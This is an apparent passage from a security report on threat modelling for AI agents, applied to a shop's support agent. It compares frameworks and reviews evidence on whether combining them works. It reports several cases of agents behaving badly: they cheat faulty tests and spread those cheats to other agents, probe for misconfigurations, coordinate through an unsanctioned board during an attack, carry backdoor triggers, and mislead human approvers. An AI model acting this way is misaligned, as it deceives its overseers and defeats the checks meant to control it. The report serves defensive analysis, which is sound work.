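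The reply doesn't help with actions the agent is allowed to take. The policy engine can determine that the agent may email Ben, but not whether the email is an honest attempt to find his parcel. Companies have the same problem with human insiders, and they rely on much more than access controls. They check references, colleagues notice odd behaviour, and most employees don't want to lose their jobs. The shop has no close equivalent for a model, apart from testing it and reading its output.

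Agents may also test access controls harder than employees do. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An employee whose request fails will probably ask a colleague for help, while an agent may try every other route it can reach, including a forgotten test account on the mail server.

The three agencies list zero trust among the normal preparations for an incident, but add that control incidents raise further issues because agents are unpredictable and can act on their own. Their extra measures include stating the limits of the task clearly, using infrastructure only once where possible, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. For the shop, a quick stop would mean the gateway can revoke the agent's credentials for every open ticket at once.

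### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, usually with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

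Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file showing each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the file was empty.

Most of this increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not get the sentence.

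Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated. One explanation is that agents treat an accepted label as permission. Another is that they learn a working method from the file, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

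Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds.

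When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that had not yet been labelled as accepted, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after the label.

These results may not apply to every agent. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

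The habit also did not always carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions then spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes, while other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints.

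### Why the frameworks miss the spread

The cheating code in Vaid's experiments broke the agents' instructions, but agents could copy it without extra access. Each one read a file it was allowed to open and used the submission tool it was meant to use, so an access check would have allowed both steps. An analyst using STRIDE would find no tampering, because the file accurately recorded what the teammates had done. ATLAS has no entry for this, because there was no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to intended communication channels, but the cheat spread through the intended channel.

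Restricting communication channels would be more effective against agents that coordinate in secret. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned message board and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson concludes from this and two other incidents, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. A team that has tested one agent therefore cannot assume that fifty copies of it will be safe together.

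The shop might run many copies of its one support agent at once. If the copies share a record of closed tickets, and an automatic check marks a ticket as solved when the customer doesn't reply within a day, they are in much the same position as Vaid's teams. An unhelpful reply that nobody answers becomes an approved example. Keeping a separate memory for each customer, which the shop already needs to do to protect against poisoned notes, would prevent most of the spread of bad examples between copies.

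Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. For example, a shop employee could phone a small sample of customers to ask whether the agent solved their problem. The shop could also delete rejected replies from any shared record, because an agent can't copy a reply it never sees. Vaid has not tested whether deletion stops the spread.

The experiments also cast doubt on the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. Their approval adds little if they have all learned from the same accepted mistakes. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, so a separate reviewer that judges each action against the rules may be more useful than a vote among agents on the same team.

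### People who approve the wrong action

Human approval is meant to catch what the rules miss, but the person approving can be wrong. An employee is an outside party in the support agent's diagram, so a reviewer using STRIDE checks them only for spoofing and repudiation. Neither category covers a genuine employee who approves a bad email when tired and later admits it.

Zero trust doesn't help either, because the gateway treats the approval as authorisation and lets the email through. ATT&CK covers deception by an attacker, such as phishing, but the support agent can mislead an employee with no attacker involved. For example, it might write a confident email telling Anna that the courier has lost her parcel when it is only delayed. The recipient and the record are both correct, so the employee can find the error only by checking the courier's website, which the agent was supposed to make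 unnecessary.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. It also recommends that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt its own actions. These rules are sensible, but the Directorate gives no estimate with them of how often approvers make mistakes.

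The shop could measure this by adding wrong emails to the approval queue and blocking them afterwards. If an employee stops 18 of 20, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 32% (at 95% confidence). The shop would need to repeat the test at different times of day, since tiredness is part of what it wants to measure.

Mistakes do less harm when actions can be reversed. The shop could hold every refund for a day so that someone can cancel it. It cannot recall an email, so emails should get the strictest checks before they are sent.

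### A model compromised before it reaches the shop

An attacker could also compromise the model before the shop uses it. Someone might poison its training data, or an insider at the provider might train it to obey a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase in a ticket.

The frameworks describe this risk better than the others. STRIDE has a cell for tampering with the language model. ATLAS covers poisoned training data, manipulated models and attacks on the AI supply chain, so the shop can name the attack and ask its provider about it. But the provider holds most of the controls and logs that these entries call for. ATLAS also covers only deliberate compromise, so it has no technique for a model that learned to take shortcuts during ordinary training.

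Testing is unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. If the model is backdoored, an attack might have close to a 0% chance of success on any ticket without the trigger phrase and close to 100% on any ticket with it. The shop could run 10,000 test tickets without the phrase and see nothing unusual.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of trusted components and cryptographic proof that agents are running the expected, unmodified code. These measures help if someone swaps the model after release, but they don't detect a flaw in the version the provider meant to release, because that version is the expected one.

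Rule B would still hold, since it doesn't rely on the model. For the emails, the shop could run important tickets through a second provider's model and have an employee review any disagreement. The two models are unlikely to share a hidden trigger, but they might share ordinary weaknesses, and the shop would have to pay for both models.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories and gives a scenario for each.

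| Category | The agencies' scenario | What the three frameworks cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | All three cover it, and zero trust supplies the main control | Little |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component | Zero trust requires fresh checks, and ATT&CK covers the supply chain attack | Little |
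| Behavioural | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs | STRIDE covers the loss of logs, ATLAS the malicious prompt, and zero trust the insider's missing rights | Shortcuts and deception with no attacker |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system slows down, then accept each other's false outputs | STRIDE covers the slowdown, and ATLAS a malicious tool that joins in later | Errors that spread by themselves |
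| Accountability | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | STRIDE covers missing records, and zero trust supplies logs | Why the model made its choice |

The frameworks cover the first two categories well because most of those risks involve excessive access. The behavioural scenario also has a human attacker, which makes behavioural risks look easier to cover than they are. The agencies' other examples of behavioural risk include agents that behave differently during testing and agents that hide vulnerabilities they have found.

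The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend much of the combination described here, advising teams to model threats with up-to-date lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's and to align controls for agents with zero trust. They also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language model applications focus on the model and may miss attacks unique to agents. This has been less true of ATLAS since MITRE began adding agent techniques to it in autumn 2025.

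System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is recommended for risks that arise between components. STPA starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and asks how each control action could lead to one. An action can be unsafe because the system takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or stops it too early.

The team could apply STPA to the support agent's emails and would find the risk of Anna's record going to Ben, as it does with STRIDE. It would also find the risk of the agent never sending a needed email, such as a reply to a customer who reports a dangerous fault in a product. This can happen without an attacker, and none of the shop's ten records includes it. The disadvantage of STPA is that the team has to reason through every action itself, without a catalogue of known examples.

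The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The support agent's work arguably goes beyond that, since it handles names, addresses and orders. A shop that followed the advice strictly might let the agent answer general questions about delivery and returns, and leave anything involving a customer record to staff.

### What other schemes add

MAESTRO is a threat modelling framework written for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Cloud Security Alliance).

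| Layer | For the support agent | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's language model | A hidden trigger |
| 2. Data operations | Tickets, help documents, memory and records | Poisoned documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software library behind the agent program | Malicious code in the library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The shop's servers | An infected software image |
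| 5. Evaluation and observability | Test tickets and logs | Private data in the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI tool that looks for attacks | An attacker who evades that tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents and tools that the agent deals with | An impostor agent |

A team using MAESTRO breaks its system into these layers, finds the threats in each, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks them, plans its defences, and then builds and monitors them. The cross-layer step is useful for finding attacks like one of Huang's examples, in which an attacker breaks into a server at layer 4 and plants false data at layer 2, which corrupts the next version of the model at layer 1. The shop would also benefit from layer 5, because the support agent's diagram doesn't show the logs and tests that many of its controls depend on.

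Huang argues that STRIDE and similar methods neglect unpredictable agents and misaligned goals. But Huang's MAESTRO framework is also mostly about attackers. By a rough count, only six of its 50 layer-specific threats, such as bias in a security agent, can do harm without an attacker. Its entry on agent goals is about an attacker manipulating them. Its cross-layer threats include misaligned goals that spread between agents, but the example starts with data poisoning.

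OWASP publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications alongside its older list for language model applications. The agentic list includes cascading failures, the exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents, which correspond to some of the risks missing from the three frameworks. It works better for checking a finished threat model than for building one, because its entries aren't tied to parts of a diagram.

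NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, SP 2400-102, on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) organises attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This could give the shop and its provider common terms for upstream compromise, but a scheme organised around attackers has no natural place for a harmful act that nobody intended.

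### The cost of more lists

MAESTRO and OWASP's agentic list would add 60 entries to the shop's 66 STRIDE cells. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours of work, some of which would need repeating whenever a list changed. Much of it would also duplicate existing records. For example, a poisoned note is already tampering in STRIDE and context poisoning in ATLAS, and recording it under two more names wouldn't protect Anna any better.

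The shop can cover most of the missing risks with less work by adding one question: what harm could this part do if nobody attacked it? The team would ask it about the agent program, the language model, the tool server and any employee who approves emails, which would raise the total from 66 cells to 70. The team would record the answers in the same way as other threats and enter "none" in the technique field where no catalogue has a match.

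A company that trains its own models or runs many agents from different suppliers has more reason to use MAESTRO, because it controls more of the seven layers. The shop might reconsider MAESTRO if it added a second agent to handle refunds. It would then have to work out what each agent could learn from the other's mistakes, and which one is responsible for a wrong payment.

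## Is there evidence that combining frameworks works?

Each extra framework takes time to apply, so a team needs to know what it gains. The claim that combining STRIDE, zero trust and ATT&CK or ATLAS "works" could mean that a team finds more threats, that it chooses better controls, or that fewer attacks succeed. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others, because a team can find more threats without fixing them, or build an excellent control against an attack that nobody tries.

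As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the full combination on an AI agent. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people using STRIDE, comparisons of framework documents, and tests of individual controls.

### How much people find with STRIDE alone

The most useful measurements predate agents built on language models. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked 57 master's students in computer science to apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. The students worked in teams, with about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's threat trees, which list specific threats under each STRIDE category. Security experts then checked each team's reported threats and counted the ones it had missed.

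They calculated two measures:

precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported / all threats that apply

In the third year of the study, the system already had login and permission controls, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
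| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour, without writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Total hours of work | 25.1 | 73.75 |

Most of the threats the students reported were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of those that applied. They found the method fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Results varied widely between teams. The team with the smallest diagram found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. Without the best team, average recall in the first two years would drop to about 29%.

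Because recall was low, a second framework could help teams find many of the threats they missed. But the experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's own threat trees, which the students had in front of them. A team that overlooks most of one list may overlook much of ATLAS too. Recall could also be lower on an agent, because the trees predate prompt injection.

Changing how a team applies STRIDE has not clearly helped. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises an experiment in which teams that checked the interactions between elements did better than teams that checked one element at a time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

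The number of threats a team reports is a poor measure of its work. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using STRIDE with a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards a shorter list. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. However, 15 of the STRIDE team's threats had too little detail to assess, such as a note that a phone could be hacked, with no explanation of how, which left 12 usable threats against 13. A combined model might help, since a record that needs a technique and an enforcement point is harder to leave vague, but nobody seems to have measured this.

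### AegisShield

Grofsky (2025) comes closer to testing a combination. In Grofsky's tool, AegisShield, a language model uses STRIDE to generate threats to a system and matches them to ATT&CK techniques, using current reports of vulnerabilities and attacks. Grofsky tried it on 15 case studies and compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had identified.

The generated descriptions were significantly easier to read and were significantly similar in meaning to the experts' threats. The tool matched 85.4% of threats to an ATT&CK technique.

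These results show that a language model can produce a readable first draft in the right vocabulary, but not that the threats are real. With more than 30 generated threats for every expert one, some close matches are likely even if many of the others are wrong. Similar wording can hide an important difference. "An attacker steals customer records through the login page" and "an attacker steals customer records through the agent's memory" are worded almost identically, but the shop would need different controls for them. A threat can also match a genuine ATT&CK technique without applying to the system.

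None of Grofsky's three hypotheses compares the combination with STRIDE alone, so the results can't show how much ATT&CK added. ISADM's case studies also lack this comparison, and its developers already knew how the attacks they studied had happened.

### Scoring the frameworks against a list of threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) compares 16 frameworks by what their documents cover. The researchers started with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and had a language model propose threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed these, and the final list has 193 items in nine categories.

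The researchers scored each framework on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored 2 or 3. The table shows the top four frameworks and the lowest.

| Framework | Coverage | Share of items scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
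| US defence department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism (behaviour that varies from run to run), with an average score of 1.23, followed by data leakage at 1.34. Five items scored 1 in every framework, and three of those concern specialised planning algorithms that a simple support agent wouldn't use.

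The abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category. That can't be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover most of at least one category. The body of the paper states instead that no category has a high average score across all 16 frameworks.

How the researchers built the list also affects the ranking. They told the language model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST publications already covered. This kept the list focused on multi-agent systems but probably lowered the scores of NIST's frameworks.

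STRIDE, NIST's zero trust architecture and ATT&CK are not among the 16, and the study scores no combinations. The results do set limits on what a pair of frameworks could cover. If one covers a share *a* of the items and the other a share *b*, their joint coverage lies between:

max(a, b) and min(1, a + b)

Together, ATLAS and the OWASP initiative cover at least 65.3% and at most 97.4% of the 193 items. The upper limit is 188 items because no framework covers the other five, and the 16 frameworks together cover all 188. Adding a document can never reduce joint coverage, however poor the document is, so a rise in coverage is weak evidence for combining frameworks. It doesn't show that a team with 16 documents would read them all, let alone find 97.4% of the threats.

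### Do teams choose better controls?

The third year of Scandariato and colleagues' study provides a little evidence about controls. Four teams wrote security requirements for logins and permissions before using STRIDE, and wrote requirements again afterwards. In the first round, all four neglected logins, although the assignment required them. They assumed that the system would be able to identify its customers.

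After the STRIDE analysis, the teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted channels to carry them, and sessions that expire. They also added a second layer of protection in case a permission check failed. The improvement is encouraging, but the teams had spent many more hours on the system by then, and no comparison group tried again without STRIDE. These observations, which Scandariato and colleagues call preliminary, also concern STRIDE by itself.

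Papers on agent security sometimes map one framework to another when a test would be more useful. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a layered framework called MAAIS and validates it by matching its layers to ATLAS tactics. The paper calls this exercise preliminary but concludes that it "helps confirm" that the design deals with those tactics effectively, even though a match shows only that someone expects a control to help.

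### Do fewer attacks succeed?

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a large review, shows how often researchers leave that expectation untested. It screened 186 sources on malicious attacks against agents, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98. From these it extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards.

| What the safeguard does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
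| Detects an attack | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contains the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Repairs what the attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Supports recovery afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

Nearly a third of the safeguards only detect attacks, so a person or another control still has to stop them. Very few help after an attack, which is a problem for memory attacks because a poisoned note remains until someone removes it.

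The sources link particular safeguards to particular attacks in 660 pairs, of which researchers had directly tested 278. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Strong protection has therefore been shown in tests for about 5% of the 660 pairs. The true share may be higher, since most of the pairs have not been tested.

The review also has a chart that links classes of attack to families of defence. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these links show relevance, not measured effectiveness. For example, the chart links memory attacks to detection, but two defences tested against AgentPoison, an attack that plants text in the material an agent searches, gave only limited protection. A team that picks a control for an ATLAS technique from a catalogue relies on the same kind of link.

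Some individual controls do reduce successful attacks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* cites Microsoft research on datamarking, which inserts special characters throughout outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. In those experiments, datamarking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Ali and colleagues found that external policy enforcement prevented more attacks than ordinary permissions.

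Both results concern a control, not how a team chose it. A developer could adopt datamarking after reading one paper, without any threat model. Rule B would stop Ben from getting Anna's record however he worded his ticket, but an experienced engineer might have thought of that rule without STRIDE or ATLAS. There is a plausible mechanism by which combining frameworks would reduce successful attacks, but no one has tested the claim directly.

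### The work is slow

Scandariato and colleagues' students produced 0.9 correct threats an hour, including the time spent writing threats up. At that rate, the shop's ten threat records would take about 11 hours, not counting the time to attach techniques, controls or log entries. The researchers estimate that one analyst going through every element would need up to 7 working days for the smallest student diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

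Teams can shorten the work by analysing similar elements together, as the students did, or by setting a time limit. Among the ten teams in the first two years, those that spent longer did not find more correct threats, although ten teams are too few to show that time makes no difference. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) cites a case study in which practitioners saw value in STRIDE despite the manual effort.

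The shop could also start with the most valuable part, which is tracing how a ticket might lead to the wrong customer's record. This takes an afternoon, and it produced Rule B. The shop could match every minor threat to two catalogues later.

### Agents change faster than documents

A threat model can be out of date within weeks if the provider replaces the model, a developer adds a tool, or an MCP server changes a tool's description after approval. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that defences against such changes rely solely on versioning. Versioning helps only if someone notices and checks the new version.

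The best response is to turn as much of the threat model as possible into automatic tests, like the script that checks Rule B. A person still has to update the diagram and the list of residual risks, and a busy team may not do it.

### Coverage charts reward filled boxes

A manager who sees a chart with three empty boxes will probably ask the team to fill them, and writing "monitoring" in a box is much quicker than building a control that works.

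*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* shows that a full row in a coverage table can be misleading. It compares 12 defences across seven categories of MCP threat. Zero trust is marked in all seven categories but covers only 30% of the individual threats. No defence covers more than 34%.

A chart is still a good way to find gaps, because an empty box means nobody has thought of a control or none exists. In filled boxes, the shop could replace the tick with the result and date of the last test, such as "0 leaks in 100 attempts, 1 December". This is harder to fake than a tick and shows when a test is overdue.

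### Analysts disagree about the mappings

If two analysts map the same threat differently, the combined model depends partly on who wrote it. Truong-Le and colleagues had two people code the same 98 sources independently. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 appeared on both lists.

When both had recorded the same item, they agreed on the class of attack 79% of the time, but on where a safeguard takes effect only 41% of the time. The kappa scores were 0.75 and 0.37 respectively, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

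Disagreement over a threat's label often does no harm, since the shop can call a poisoned note tampering or elevation of privilege and still separate its customers' memories. Disagreement over where a control takes effect is more serious, because a team may believe the gateway enforces a rule that appears only in the model's instructions. The shop's engineers should agree more often than the two coders, since they can inspect the system. Two of them could fill in the enforcement point separately and settle any difference by sending a request that the control should block.

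### How to test the combination

A controlled experiment could measure all three possible benefits on the same agent. It might run as follows:

1. Researchers build a working support agent. A separate group attacks it and lists every failure that it can reproduce, including some that need no attacker. The list should include attacks spread over several tickets, because 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' review take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted text.
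2. The researchers assign teams at random to use STRIDE alone, STRIDE with a short list of example attacks on agents, or STRIDE with zero trust and the two MITRE catalogues. Every team gets the same documentation, training time and working hours.
3. Experts who don't know which method a team used check its threats against the list of reproduced failures. This measures precision and recall without treating any framework's own catalogue as the full set of threats. The experts also check plausible threats that are not on the list.
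4. Each team chooses controls within a fixed budget, and engineers build them. The researchers then send ordinary tickets to count how many legitimate requests each version of the agent refuses.
5. New attackers get the same number of attempts against each version. The researchers record the share of attempts that succeed and the share of versions that leak at least once.

Equal working hours matter because a team with three frameworks might otherwise find more threats by working longer. The group with example attacks is needed because any gain from the full combination might come from seeing a few good examples.

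The main difficulty is the number of teams. To compare two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between teams and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study, recall had a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting a rise in recall from 36% to 51% would therefore take about 44 teams per group, or 528 people in three groups of four-person teams. Detecting a rise to 61% would take only 16 teams per group, or 192 people.

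More attacks can't make up for too few teams, because sending ten thousand tickets to one version would measure that version precisely but reveal little about the method used to produce it.

The study would need fewer people if each team analysed two agents, using a different method for each, but a team that had studied ATLAS would still know it when using STRIDE alone. A cheaper first study could stop after step 3 and measure only whether teams find more threats. If teams with a short list of examples did as well as teams with the full combination, the shop could skip most of the mapping.
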